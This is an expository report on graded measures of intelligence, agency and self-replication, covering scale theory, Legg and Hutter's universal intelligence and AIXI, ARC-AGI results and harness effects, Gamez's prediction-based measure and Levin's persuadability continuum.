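# Measuring intelligence, agency and self-replication by degree in living and artificial systems

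## What it means to measure intelligence, agency and self-replication by degree

A graded measure is one on which systems can have more or less of a property, rather than simply having or lacking it. Length is graded in this sense, unlike being a prime number. Psychologists, biologists and computer scientists have proposed graded measures of intelligence, agency and self-replication in living and artificial systems. In everyday speech, people treat all three sometimes as matters of degree and sometimes as all-or-nothing. For example, they say that one dog is cleverer than another, but also that a pocket calculator is not intelligent at all. Whether a graded measure improves on the yes-or-no question depends on what it measures and how much can be concluded from its numbers.

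### The three properties

The working definition of intelligence in this report is how well a system solves problems and reaches goals across a range of environments, including some that are new to it. An environment is whatever a system receives inputs from and acts on. The definition follows the common core that Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, drew from a list of 72 earlier definitions: intelligence belongs to an agent in some environment, and it involves adapting to novel situations. Psychologists agree on little beyond that. Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, review theories based variously on one general factor, seven primary abilities, processing speed and working memory capacity.

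Agency is the capacity to act independently, make decisions and influence an environment in pursuit of goals. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) gives roughly this definition as the consensus across psychology, sociology, philosophy and biology, with disagreement mainly over how much intention and autonomy an agent needs. A goal need not be a conscious wish. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) allow in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that a robot can cross a room and do complex work there without any beliefs like a person's.

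A system self-replicates when it makes more systems like itself from materials in its environment. Evolution also requires variation that offspring inherit, as the biologist Dornhaus explains in *Aliens Are Likely to Be Smart But Not "Intelligent"*.

Intelligence, agency and self-replication can easily occur separately. A growing crystal copies its pattern, since each new layer takes its arrangement from the layer beneath, but it pursues no goal and does nothing to get around an obstacle that blocks one of its faces. A chess program plays far better than its programmers but never makes another chess program. A mule forages, learns and avoids danger, but is almost always sterile. Intelligence and agency can also vary independently of each other. A language model (a program trained on large bodies of text to produce text) that only answers when someone writes to it can handle a great variety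 of problems but starts nothing on its own, whereas a thermostat acts all day without supervision but solves only one problem.

Six systems will serve as recurring examples.

| System | What it pursues | What it can handle | Where new ones come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | A set temperature | One variable, one switch | A factory |
| Amoeba | Food, safety | Sensing and moving through changing surroundings, with a single cell | It divides in two |
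| Flatworm | Food, shelter from light | Simple learning, with a very small brain | Some species tear in two and regrow the missing parts; others mate |
| Crow | Food, mates, safety | Unfamiliar problems, in some species with tools | A breeding pair |
| Person | Goals of every sort, including ones chosen on reflection | The widest range of any animal | A breeding pair |
| Language model | Whatever its training and instructions set | Many kinds of problem in text and code | Anyone or anything able to copy its files |

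### Forms an answer can take

Ordered levels describe a system's agency in more detail than a yes-or-no label. The Society of Automotive Engineers sorts driving automation into six levels, starting from level 0, at which the human driver performs every task. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapt the scheme to AI agents in general, starting from a system that can act only as the person directing it dictates. *Active Inference* (2026) objects that a single scale oversimplifies autonomy, which has several dimensions. It is unclear, for example, whether a car that needs no supervision on a single mapped route is more autonomous than one that can drive anywhere but needs occasional supervision.

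A single number, such as an IQ score or an average success rate, makes any two systems comparable, but calculating it requires deciding how much each ability counts towards the total.

A profile avoids that rule by listing a system's scores separately instead of adding them into a single number. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel draw up "agentic profiles" on four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy (roughly, how much a system can affect its environment), goal complexity and generality. They profile AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go; the chatbot ChatGPT-3.5; the language model Claude 3.5 with access to tools; and Waymo's driverless car. Other writers choose other dimensions. The philosopher Leonard Dung uses five, including planning and intentionality, according to *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026). The paper also points out that a profile gives the degree of each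 capacity but does not specify what type of agency is present.

Biology gives a good reason to use profiles, since in Dornhaus's survey of animal cognition one ability is a poor predictor of others. The reed warbler can tell a cuckoo's egg from its own by extremely subtle differences, yet it feeds a cuckoo chick that looks nothing like its own young. A single score for "recognising offspring" would average a very good performance with a very poor one and hide the difference.

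A measure can also combine a yes-or-no test with levels. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) sets a minimum for each of several dimensions, including goal-directed behaviour and learning, and grades systems above the minimum as intermediate or advanced.

Profiles lead naturally to a partial order, a ranking in which some pairs of systems cannot be ranked against each other. The usual rule is that system A ranks above system B if A scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. If each system scores higher than the other on some dimension, the rule does not rank them. For example, Dornhaus describes a cactus bee that has a built-in ability to find and handle one species of cactus flower, and probably does so very efficiently. The bumble bee wastes time learning what a flower is but can then feed from almost any kind. The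 cactus bee ranks higher on efficiency and the bumble bee ranks higher on flexibility. Further observation will not settle which is more intelligent, because the gap in the ranking comes from the bees' different strengths, and closing it requires deciding how much flexibility is worth.

### What the numbers permit

The psychologist S. S. Stevens worked out when it is legitimate to do arithmetic with the numbers a measure yields. He did so after a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had spent seven years failing to agree on whether anyone can measure human sensation. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) classified scales by the changes one can make to their numbers without losing information.

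On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers has meaning. The Mohs scale ranks minerals by hardness from 1 to 10, but any other numbers in the same order would work as well. A mineral at 8 is harder than one at 4, but not necessarily twice as hard, and the difference in hardness between 4 and 5 may not equal the difference between 7 and 8.

On an interval scale, differences are also meaningful. Celsius and Fahrenheit are the standard examples, and a formula of the form x′ = ax + b converts one to the other. A rise from 10 to 20 °C equals a rise from 20 to 30 °C, and both are rises of 18 degrees in Fahrenheit. The conversion does not preserve ratios. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives the example of an object at 60 °C, which is not twice as hot as one at 30 °C. In Fahrenheit the same readings are 140 and 86, a ratio of about 1.6. The zero of each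 scale is a convention and does not mark an absence of temperature.

A ratio scale has a true zero, so ratios are meaningful as well as differences. The only permitted change is multiplication by a constant, x′ = ax. Length is the plainest example, since a plank twice as long as another in metres is also twice as long in inches. Temperature in kelvin is also on a ratio scale because it starts from absolute zero, and on that scale the hotter of the two objects is only about 10 per cent hotter.

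Saying that one system is "twice as intelligent" as another therefore requires a ratio scale. Stevens classified intelligence tests lower, as ordinal scales that "try to approximate interval scales", and thought that psychologists could do without a definition of zero intelligence because the amount of a human attribute is usually large compared with how much it varies between people. This reasoning works for comparing people, but not for a scale meant to run from thermostats through amoebas to people, because much of the dispute there is about where zero lies.

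Even adding levels on ordinal scales can mislead, because the ranking can depend on how the levels are numbered. Suppose system A is at level 4 for autonomy and level 1 for generality, while system B is at level 2 for both. A totals 5 and B totals 4, so A ranks higher. Only the order matters on an ordinal scale, so generality levels 1, 2 and 3 could equally be numbered 1, 5 and 6. A would still total 5, but B would total 7 and rank higher.

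Some recent work does claim ratio scales. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) assign a task the level L = −log_B(p), where p is the share of the world's population that would succeed at it and B is the base of the logarithm. With B = 10, a task that one person in ten can do is at level 1, and one that one in a hundred can do is at level 2. The scale has a well-defined zero, a task that everyone passes, but this marks an absence of difficulty for humans, not an absence of intelligence. Doubling the level means squaring the success rate, so "twice" has a precise sense, though probably not the one most people would hear in "twice as intelligent". Relying on human reference points is not an objection by itself, since the metre, as Romero and colleagues note, began as an agreed fraction of the distance from the pole to the equator.

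Statisticians have long disputed Stevens's rules. Velleman and Wilkinson's *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* criticises the use of his categories to guide the design of statistical software, and Stevens conceded that researchers often get fruitful results by averaging ordinal data. The dispute is mostly about which calculations are useful, and it does not justify claims about ratios on a scale that lacks a true zero.

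### Difference of degree and difference of kind

The choice of scale reflects an older disagreement about whether cells, animals and machines differ in degree or in kind. Darwin, in *Comparison of the Mental Powers of Man and the Lower Animals*, part of *The Descent of Man* (1871), called the difference in mind between humans and the higher animals "one of degree and not of kind". He added that the mental gap between a lamprey and an ape is much wider than the gap between an ape and a person, and that countless intermediate forms fill the wider gap. The philosopher Daniel Dennett extended the idea beyond animals. He placed intelligence on a spectrum and proposed the "intentional stance", which means predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, whatever it is made of. In *Cognition spaces*, Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026) give the current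 biological version. They hold that feedback control, learning and information processing already occur in rudimentary form in single cells and even in some non-living systems, so a cell's movement along a chemical gradient and a person's reasoning differ in amount and organisation. The biologist Michael Levin, a co-author of the paper, has developed his own continuum from this starting point.

Others hold that a real mind or agent needs a specific organisation, which a system either has or lacks, though they disagree about which organisation that is. Solé and colleagues list nervous systems, the manipulation of symbols and intentional states among the candidates. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel summarise a well-known philosophical version, in which agency depends on mental states that cause action. For example, a person reaches for a cup because she wants coffee and believes that the cup contains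 some. A thermostat has nothing that plays the part of the desire or the belief, so a defender of this view would give it no agency at all, and would take any small positive score as a sign that the measure is tracking something else, such as mere regulation. Those who require a specific organisation worry that a definition that covers everything that responds to its surroundings makes cognition trivial.

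Comparative psychology supports the degree view over part of the range. Researchers have repeatedly proposed skills as uniquely human, and Dornhaus recounts how tool use, symbolic signals and other such skills were then found in other species, with several found in insects. Pothos and Widdows also find no qualitative gap between human intelligence and that of many animals, apart from complex language. Their evidence includes reports that New Caledonian crows make hooked tools to catch insects, and work that puts the crow family's problem-solving on a par with that of chimpanzees. These findings weaken the case for a line between humans and other animals, but they have much less bearing on a line between animals and thermostats, because nearly all the evidence comes from creatures with nervous systems.

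The two positions are also closer than they sound. Dornhaus accepts that more cells or more connections of the same types may produce outcomes that differ in quality. Someone can also accept degrees while rejecting a single ranking. The primatologist Frans de Waal, whom Højer and colleagues cite against the phrase "degrees of intelligence", argues that different kinds of cognition need not form a hierarchy. This is an objection to using a single number, but a profile or a partial order can accommodate it.

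### Which systems researchers call intelligent

Højer and colleagues asked researchers the yes-or-no question between November 2024 and January 2025. The 303 complete responses came mostly from academics, in fields including language processing, machine learning, cognitive science and neuroscience. Respondents volunteered through mailing lists and social media, and most worked in North America or north-western Europe, so the sample leans towards Western academics interested in the question.

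Respondents largely agreed on the criteria for intelligence. About 86 per cent chose generalisation as relevant, about 83 per cent chose adaptability, and a similar share chose reasoning. Only 29 per cent agreed that the language models of the time were intelligent, and about 40 per cent expected future systems based on similar technology to be. Some 56 per cent of students called those models intelligent, while about 77 per cent of senior researchers disagreed. Much stronger models have since replaced the ones they judged. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* presents a case for a different answer, based on consistency: people infer one another's intelligence from conversation and problem-solving without looking inside anyone's head, and should judge machines in the same way.

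The survey also asked respondents to mark every entity on a list that they considered intelligent. Nearly everyone marked the average human adult. Cats and ants each got more votes than any artificial system on the list, and language-model chatbots ranked between ants and amoebas. Autonomous agents running on language models got slightly fewer votes than plain chatbots, so respondents overall did not treat added agency as added intelligence.

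The survey counted how many researchers called each system intelligent, so the ranking, with people at the top and amoebas near the bottom, measures agreement among researchers rather than how intelligent each system is. If every respondent had considered ants intelligent, but only barely, ants would have tied with people. Some respondents objected to the yes-or-no format. One wrote that language models were more intelligent than earlier systems along certain dimensions, such as breadth of knowledge, and that no threshold separates the intelligent from the unintelligent. Another thought the concept of intelligence was useless for assessing both animals and machines. Of the whole sample, 62 per cent believed that no existing test measures intelligence adequately.

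## Intelligence as average success across environments and as efficiency of learning

One way to put very different systems on a single scale is to test them all in many environments and average the results. The best-known mathematical version is *Universal Intelligence*, in which the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) reduced a large collection of earlier definitions to an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and defined each part of that phrase mathematically.

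### Building the formula

The agent and the environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. The agent's policy is the rule, possibly random, that it uses to choose each action based on everything that has happened so far. The environment is a similar rule for producing the next observation and reward. The set-up doesn't depend on how the agent works inside, so the agent could be a program, a dog or a person pressing keys.

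Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a guessing game. In each round, the player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed. A correct guess earns 1 and a wrong guess earns 0. With fair coins, a player who always guesses one head earns 0.5 per round on average, and a player who always guesses two earns 0.25. If each coin lands heads nine times in ten, two heads come up 81 per cent of the time, and a player who notices this and switches to guessing two will soon overtake a player who keeps guessing one.

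Legg and Hutter use a reward in place of a stated goal because many animals and machines cannot understand instructions, and animal trainers already use food in the same way.

An agent's value in an environment, V, is the total reward it can expect there, which depends on how much later rewards count. Suppose a hasty agent quickly finds a way to get 0.9 per round, while a curious one gets only 0.2 per round for 80 rounds of exploring and 1.0 per round after that. After 100 rounds the hasty agent has about 90 and the curious one has 36, but after round 640 the curious one stays ahead. Discounting later rewards at a fixed rate would determine which agent scores higher, but it would also limit how far ahead planning is useful, to about 20 rounds at a rate of 5 per cent per round. Legg and Hutter avoid choosing a rate by admitting only environments in which the total reward can never exceed 1.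 The timing of rewards is then part of each environment's definition, and V always lies between 0 and 1.

The last step is to combine the values from different environments. Legg and Hutter include every environment that a computer could simulate, subject to the limit on total reward. There are infinitely many of these, so they cannot all have the same weight, and Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler ones. They base this on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Someone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial fits the same numbers and continues with 58. Intelligence tests count 10 as the correct answer, and Legg and Hutter wanted their measure to reward the same preference for simple hypotheses.

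They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object on a chosen reference machine. The reference machine is in effect a programming language. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, whereas a long record of coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. The universal intelligence of a policy π is then

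Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all the environments μ.

Simple environments weigh most because each extra bit of complexity halves the weight, so an environment of 10 bits counts 1/256 as much as one of 2 bits. An environment of K bits has weight 2^(−K), which is the probability of producing a particular K-bit program by tossing a coin for each bit. A complex environment is not necessarily difficult, since it can have an intricate structure and still give the full reward whatever the agent does.

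Nobody can calculate the sum exactly. It has infinitely many terms, and each depends on K, the length of the shortest program that produces the environment. To be sure that a program is the shortest, a researcher would have to rule out every shorter one. Some of those programs never stop, and no general procedure can identify which. Researchers can therefore only approximate K from above, by finding shorter and shorter programs.

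Legg and Hutter could still rank some agents by reasoning about them. IBM's Deep Blue plays chess extremely well, but chess takes many bits to describe and so has little weight, and Deep Blue would get little reward in other environments. A crude learner that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation would lose badly at chess, but it ranks higher because it can exploit simple regularities almost everywhere. A learner that also takes its last two rounds into account ranks higher still, because it can succeed where the reward depends on alternating between two actions. Planning ahead helps further. In an environment modelled on a playground slide, resting at the bottom gives a small reward, while climbing gives none until the ride down in the next round. Over the two rounds, climbing gives more than five times as much reward as resting, but an agent that looks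 only one round ahead will rest.

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment consistent with its experience, weights each by its simplicity, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI is not computable either, but it marks the top of the scale. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses the scale as a continuum that ends at AIXI, on which human-level AI and superintelligence need no exact thresholds.

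### A version that can be run

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, avoided calculating K by drawing environments at random. They generated programs bit by bit, so each extra bit in a program's length made it half as likely to be drawn. A plain average over the sample therefore roughly reproduces the weighting in the formula. They called the result the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ).

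Their reference machine was an extended version of BF, a programming language with only eight symbols. They discarded any program that needed more than 1,000 steps in a round, because a program that runs for too long is in practice no different from one that never stops. They also ran each program a second time with gains and losses swapped, so that an agent acting at random scores zero. Random behaviour is therefore the null model against which the other agents are compared.

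Legg and Veness tested six kinds of agent. At 100,000 rounds per program, their order from lowest to highest was:

| Agent | How it chooses actions |
|---|---|
| Random (AIQ of 0) | At random |
| Freq | Usually takes the action with the best average reward so far, ignoring observations |
| Q(0) | Learns what reward to expect from each action in each situation |
| Q(λ) | A more general form of the same method |
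| HLQ(λ) | Like Q(λ), but adjusts its own learning rate |
| MC-AIXI | Builds a model of the environment and plans with it, as a practical approximation to AIXI |

This is the order that Legg and Veness expected. With fewer rounds, every learner scored lower and MC-AIXI no longer scored highest, apparently because its more complex model takes longer to learn. More planning effort consistently raised MC-AIXI's score, but lengthening the history it could use seemed to stop helping at a depth of eight.

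The experiment shows that an approximation to the formula can rank learning programs sensibly. It gives much weaker support for using it to compare a crow with a language model, because all the agents were programs built for this kind of task and received observations and rewards in exactly the form they were designed for.

### The choice of reference machine

The weights can decide how two agents rank, even with only three environments. Agent A does well in the simplest environment and badly in the other two, while agent B does fairly well in the simplest and perfectly in the other two. A ranks higher only if the simplest environment has enough weight.

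| Environment | Complexity | Weight | A's value | B's value | Added to A's score | Added to B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 bits | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.225 | 0.175 |
| Second | 5 bits | 0.03125 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.00625 | 0.03125 |
| Third | 10 bits | 0.00098 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.0002 | 0.00098 |
| Total | | | | | 0.231 | 0.207 |

Agent A scores higher, although B's plain average is 0.9 and A's is 0.43. Suppose a different reference machine has a short program for the second environment and a longer one for the first, so that their complexities swap. A's score then falls to 0.078 and B's rises to 0.273, even though neither agent's behaviour has changed.

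Legg and Hutter describe K as nearly independent of the machine. They rely on the invariance theorem, which says that switching machines changes complexities by at most a constant, the length of a program that lets one machine simulate the other. This constant hardly matters for very long strings, but in the intelligence score it is in the exponent. A 3-bit difference reversed the ranking of A and B, and a 10-bit difference can change a weight by a factor of about 1,000.

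Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that a version of AIXI that is optimal for one machine can score close to the minimum on another. The second machine's shortest programs produce an environment that never gives any reward if the agent starts with the action this AIXI would choose, and always gives full reward if it starts with any other. This environment can have 99.9 per cent of the total weight. In that case, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. The programs for all the ordinary environments only have to be about 10 bits longer on the second machine than they are on the first. Leike and Hutter also show that any computable policy, including one that does nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum on a suitably chosen machine. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

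The same machines cause trouble for AIXI, since it uses complexity to form its expectations. If it starts out nearly certain that any departure from a routine leads to permanent disaster, it may never try anything else and so never discover its mistake. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) repeats the point and notes that extra exploration eases the problem. That helps the agent, but a researcher still has to choose which machine to use for scoring.

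Defenders reply that the bad machines are contrived. Legg and Veness accept that such machines exist, but they expected a simple, fairly natural machine to give sensible results, and the first one they tried did. Their ranking also held up when they changed the number of symbols on the machine's tape or swapped the positions of the reward and the observation. These are small changes to a single machine, so the results show only that the ranking is stable across similar machines.

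A more general defence would define which machines are natural. Leike and Hutter consider requiring that an acceptable machine and some standard machine can each imitate the other with a short program, but the standard machine must still be chosen. They also report that Markus Müller tried to average over all machines according to how easily they imitate one another, and found that no such average exists.

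Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, gives up neutrality by using a language model as the reference machine. The test items are sequences to continue. Each hint that lets the model continue a sequence correctly has a score in bits, which adds a term for how improbable the model finds the hint to a term for the computation needed. The item's difficulty is the lowest such score, which approximates the effort of searching for the answer. The hint "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy" is a short program for a language model, but a bare Turing machine would first have to be given a great deal of geography. On the 51 items that the small model Qwen3-14B could certify, the success of twelve language models fell as difficulty rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79.

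This makes the choice of machine easier to justify, since it builds in knowledge that people share, but rankings can still change with the machine. With Qwen3-14B as the reference, Claude Haiku 4.5's fitted success rate falls to one third at 105 bits and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's at 94. With Phi-4 as the reference, the figures are 97 and 125, which reverses the order. Part of the difference may come from the items, because each reference model certifies its own set. GPT-5.6 Sol comes first with either reference. A ranking therefore deserves trust to the extent that it holds across machines that people have some reason to use.

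### Whether simplicity deserves the weight

People can agree on the machine and still dispute the emphasis on simple environments. In the three-environment case, the first environment has 89 per cent of the total weight. Alexander's *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that the full measure has the same bias. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet performance in environments of up to 100 bits almost completely determines an agent's score. A thermostat could conceivably outscore Deep Blue, because the simple environments in which its one rule works carry much more weight than chess.

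Part of this objection applies to any weighted sum. If infinitely many weights add up to a finite total, some finite group of environments must hold nearly all of it, so the question is which group. A limit of 100 bits allows up to about 10^30 programs. Legg and Veness found that their sampled environments with programs of fewer than 5 symbols were uninteresting, but by 30 symbols, or roughly 100 bits, many seemed incomprehensible to them. The measure does favour environments that are simple in this sense, but many of them are well beyond what people find easy.

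Alexander's alternative treats each environment as one vote for whichever agent earns more there, however small the lead. In the three-environment case, B would win by two votes to one on either machine. With infinitely many environments there may be no majority, so Alexander uses an ultrafilter, a mathematical object that specifies which infinite sets of environments are winning coalitions. Different ultrafilters can give different winners. Mathematicians have proved that suitable ultrafilters exist, but also that nobody can write one down explicitly. The method removes the bias towards simplicity but introduces another arbitrary choice, and it can't be used to test anything.

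In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski reject the reason for favouring simpler environments. They argue that "simplicity" is vague and say they know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be real. Simple and complex things exist side by side throughout nature, as with elementary particles and galaxies, or cells and mammals. They accept that simplicity is useful in machine learning, where simpler hypotheses can be easier to compute and can generalise better to new data, but these benefits do not require the world itself to be simple.

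Kolmogorov complexity is exact once someone has chosen a machine, so the charge of vagueness is weaker than the objection that exactness does not make the weights true. Legg and Hutter reply, in part, that their measure is meant to reward good judgement, which sometimes fails. They imagine a game in which a questioner points to one $10 note after another and asks "Yes or no?". A player who says yes earns each of the first twelve notes but is shot for saying yes to the thirteenth. A dim player who has missed the pattern might say no and survive, but only by luck. On this reading, the weights express which expectations are reasonable before there is much evidence, and they need not match how often each kind of environment occurs. This defends some preference for simple patterns but does not show that each extra bit of complexity should halve the weight.

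Dropping the weights would not work either. In the three-environment case, A beats B in one environment and B beats A in two, so a partial order that requires an agent to do at least as well everywhere leaves them unranked. Leike and Hutter prove that over all computable environments, no agent ranks above any other under this order, because every policy outscores its rival in some environment. Any ranking this broad therefore needs some weighting. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) points out that every such weighting assumes that success in one environment can be meaningfully compared with success in another and added to it.

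### Efficiency in acquiring skills

Universal intelligence measures how much reward an agent gets, regardless of how it became able to get it. Leike and Hutter show that if rewards far in the future count for little, a table listing AIXI's moves for enough of the early rounds scores almost as well as AIXI. The table never learns anything, since whoever wrote it had already worked out the moves.

The AI researcher François Chollet proposed a definition in 2019 that deals with this case. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* summarises it as measuring how efficiently a system acquires skills rather than how well it performs a particular task. If two systems reach the same standard at an unfamiliar game, one after ten rounds and the other after ten million, they are equally skilled, but the first is more intelligent in Chollet's sense. Built-in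 knowledge counts against a system in the same way as practice, so the table of AIXI's moves gets no credit. The definition also separates a language model's skill from its intelligence, since the model's training text may have covered much of the material on a test.

Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI, to test for this. In the first two versions, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, so remembering old answers should help little. In the third version, launched in March 2026, the solver plays small interactive games without being told the rules or the goal.

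Scores rose quickly in 2026. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, announced the results of its yearly competition on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning entry scored 91.25 per cent on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, up from 24.03 per cent for the previous year's winner, and that the best competition entry on ARC-AGI-3 scored 72.56 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with a special adapter.

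The adapter matters because scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and manages what it can remember. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The same model scored 99.9 per cent with OpenAI's own harness, according to Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026). In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's scores tripled when the company let it retain its earlier reasoning and condense long histories.

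A harness can reasonably let a model remember what it has just worked out, since people playing the same games remember too. But a harness can also contain its designers' knowledge of what helps, which on Chollet's definition should count as something the system was given. An ARC-AGI-3 score therefore measures a model together with its harness, and a fair comparison has to use the same harness or account for the difference.

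It is also unclear how much of Chollet's definition the tests capture. Hernández-Orallo notes that ARC-AGI does not use Chollet's formal theory. People designed most of the items by hand and set their difficulty by how well humans do, and several versions have needed replacing because they became too easy for AI. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* does plot scores against the cost per task and calls this a key measure of efficiency. But that cost leaves out whatever was needed to learn to solve the task, including all the training a model had before the test. Two systems with the same score and the same cost per task could have needed very different amounts of experience to reach that score. The rise in scores on ARC-AGI-2 shows that AI systems have become far better at puzzles that were new to them, and a smaller part of the rise may come from more efficient learning.

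### Prediction in place of reward

In *Measuring Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems*, the computer scientist David Gamez objects to measuring intelligence by reward. In one of his examples, two agents both work out how to move a heavy rock 50 metres. Only one is strong enough to do it and collect the reward, but they are equally intelligent. People also find drinking beer and watching Netflix rewarding, and neither takes much intelligence. For animals, someone has to decide what counts as success, and Legg and Hutter themselves remark that if it were the number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth. Gamez adds that "reward" in a computer is only a label on a variable.

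Gamez's measure counts accurate predictions instead. In the same room, a dog, a person and a robot with distance sensors receive very different information, so it would be unfair to test the person on smells or the dog on colours it cannot see. The measure therefore compares each system's predictions only with that system's own later internal states, such as its sensor readings.

The predictions take the form of probabilities. For each one, Gamez calculates the Hellinger distance H between the predicted probabilities p and the actual probabilities q:

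H = √(½ Σ (√p − √q)²).

The distance is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for a complete mismatch, so 1 − H measures how good the prediction was. Suppose a maze agent is about to bump into a wall. If it gives "wall" and "no wall" equal probability, it scores about 0.46. If it gives "wall" a probability of 0.9, it scores about 0.77, and if it is certain of "wall", it scores 1. Gamez adds up these scores over all the agent's internal states, the times it makes predictions about, and the situations in the environment that it can tell apart.

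Gamez then adjusts the total in two ways. The first adjustment multiplies it by how hard the predictions are to compress, using the length of a compressed file as a stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, so that an agent gains little from predicting the same thing repeatedly. Complexity therefore raises the score, whereas it lowers an environment's weight in Legg and Hutter's formula. The second adjustment prevents double counting across environments. An agent that scores 10 in each of two nearly identical mazes gets a combined score of about 10, but if the two environments were completely different, it would get close to 20. Gamez calls the result crystallised intelligence and its rate of change over time fluid intelligence. In psychology, where the names come from, crystallised intelligence means stored knowledge and methods, and fluid intelligence means the ability to solve new problems.

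Gamez tried the measure on a simulated agent in several mazes. The agent could turn left or right or jump forward, and it sensed whether its own square and the squares ahead and to either side held a wall, a reward or nothing. Where it had no experience, it gave every outcome the same probability. Gamez first switched off its learning and made it try every movement in every position to record the actual outcomes. He then switched learning on and compared the agent's predictions with those outcomes as it explored, which gave a running value for both kinds of intelligence. The measure can therefore be calculated in real time for a very small system, but an experiment with one simple agent could not show whether it ranks different kinds of system sensibly.

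Gamez acknowledges several weaknesses. Random guesses earn some credit because they partly match the truth. Subtracting the score of a random null model would remove this credit, but some systems might then have negative intelligence. A system could also fill its memory with counters that go up by one at every step and get a high score by predicting them perfectly, without knowing anything about the world. Gamez suggests giving less weight to internal states that have little connection with the environment. Someone also has to decide which physical states of a brain or computer count as internal states and which as predictions.

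Separating intelligence from success raises a more basic difficulty. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) compares six definitions and finds those based on prediction among the most promising, but objects that they do not adequately explain how predictions relate to behaviour and its benefits. For example, Gamez's measure would give full marks to an agent that predicted every event in its maze but still walked into the walls. Chen therefore defines intelligence as the ability to predict accurately combined with the ability to benefit from the predictions. This definition requires deciding what counts as a benefit, which brings back much of the difficulty over rewards that Gamez was trying to avoid.

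## Intelligence as search effort saved, from single cells upward

Measures such as universal intelligence are hard to apply to cells, because an amoeba can't be tested in thousands of computer-generated environments. Biologists who believe that cells and tissues solve problems have therefore proposed their own graded measures. Michael Levin developed the best-known ones, first as a general account of minds and later, with the consciousness researcher Robert Chis-Ciure, as a formula.

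### Persuadability and the size of goals

Levin (2022), in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, argues that no sharp line separates systems with minds from systems without them. Evolution and embryonic development are both gradual, so it is implausible that parents without true cognition ever had offspring with it. Engineers can also combine living cells and robotics in any proportion, from a human brain that steers a wheelchair to a robot with a few cultured neurons, and no percentage marks the point at which the whole begins to think. These arguments show that a line would be hard to place, but they don't rule out a threshold, since water warms gradually and still boils at a definite temperature. They also don't show that everything on the continuum has some degree of mind.

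Levin orders systems by their persuadability, meaning the kind of tool that changes their behaviour most efficiently. To change what a mechanical clock does, someone has to alter its parts, which requires knowing how they work. A thermostat needs only a new set temperature, and the person who enters it doesn't need to know how the heating reaches it. A trainer can use rewards to teach a pigeon to tell videos of dancing from videos of martial arts, without knowing anything about its neurons. A person may change course after hearing a good argument. At each step the experimenter needs to know less about the inside of the system, because the system itself does more to produce the change.

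For Levin, only experiment can settle where a system belongs, and the right position is the one whose tools let us predict and control it best with the least effort. A thermos keeps hot drinks hot and cold drinks cold, but treating it as if it knew something predicts its behavior no better than thermodynamics does. Newton's laws alone, however, will not predict where a mouse at the top of a hill goes. Other cases, such as networks of interacting genes, are still open. Levin cites analyses of computer models in which these networks learn to associate one stimulus with another. If the networks in living cells do the same, doctors might be able to retrain them with timed doses of a drug, whereas biologists usually assume that they can change a network only by altering its genes or their connections.

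Persuadability is at best an ordinal scale, since there is no defined distance between a reward and an argument. A system's position on the scale can also vary with the behaviour being changed. A person's fever, for example, responds to aspirin but not to reasoning. Because the position depends partly on which tools people have found, Levin accepts that it is relative to the observer.

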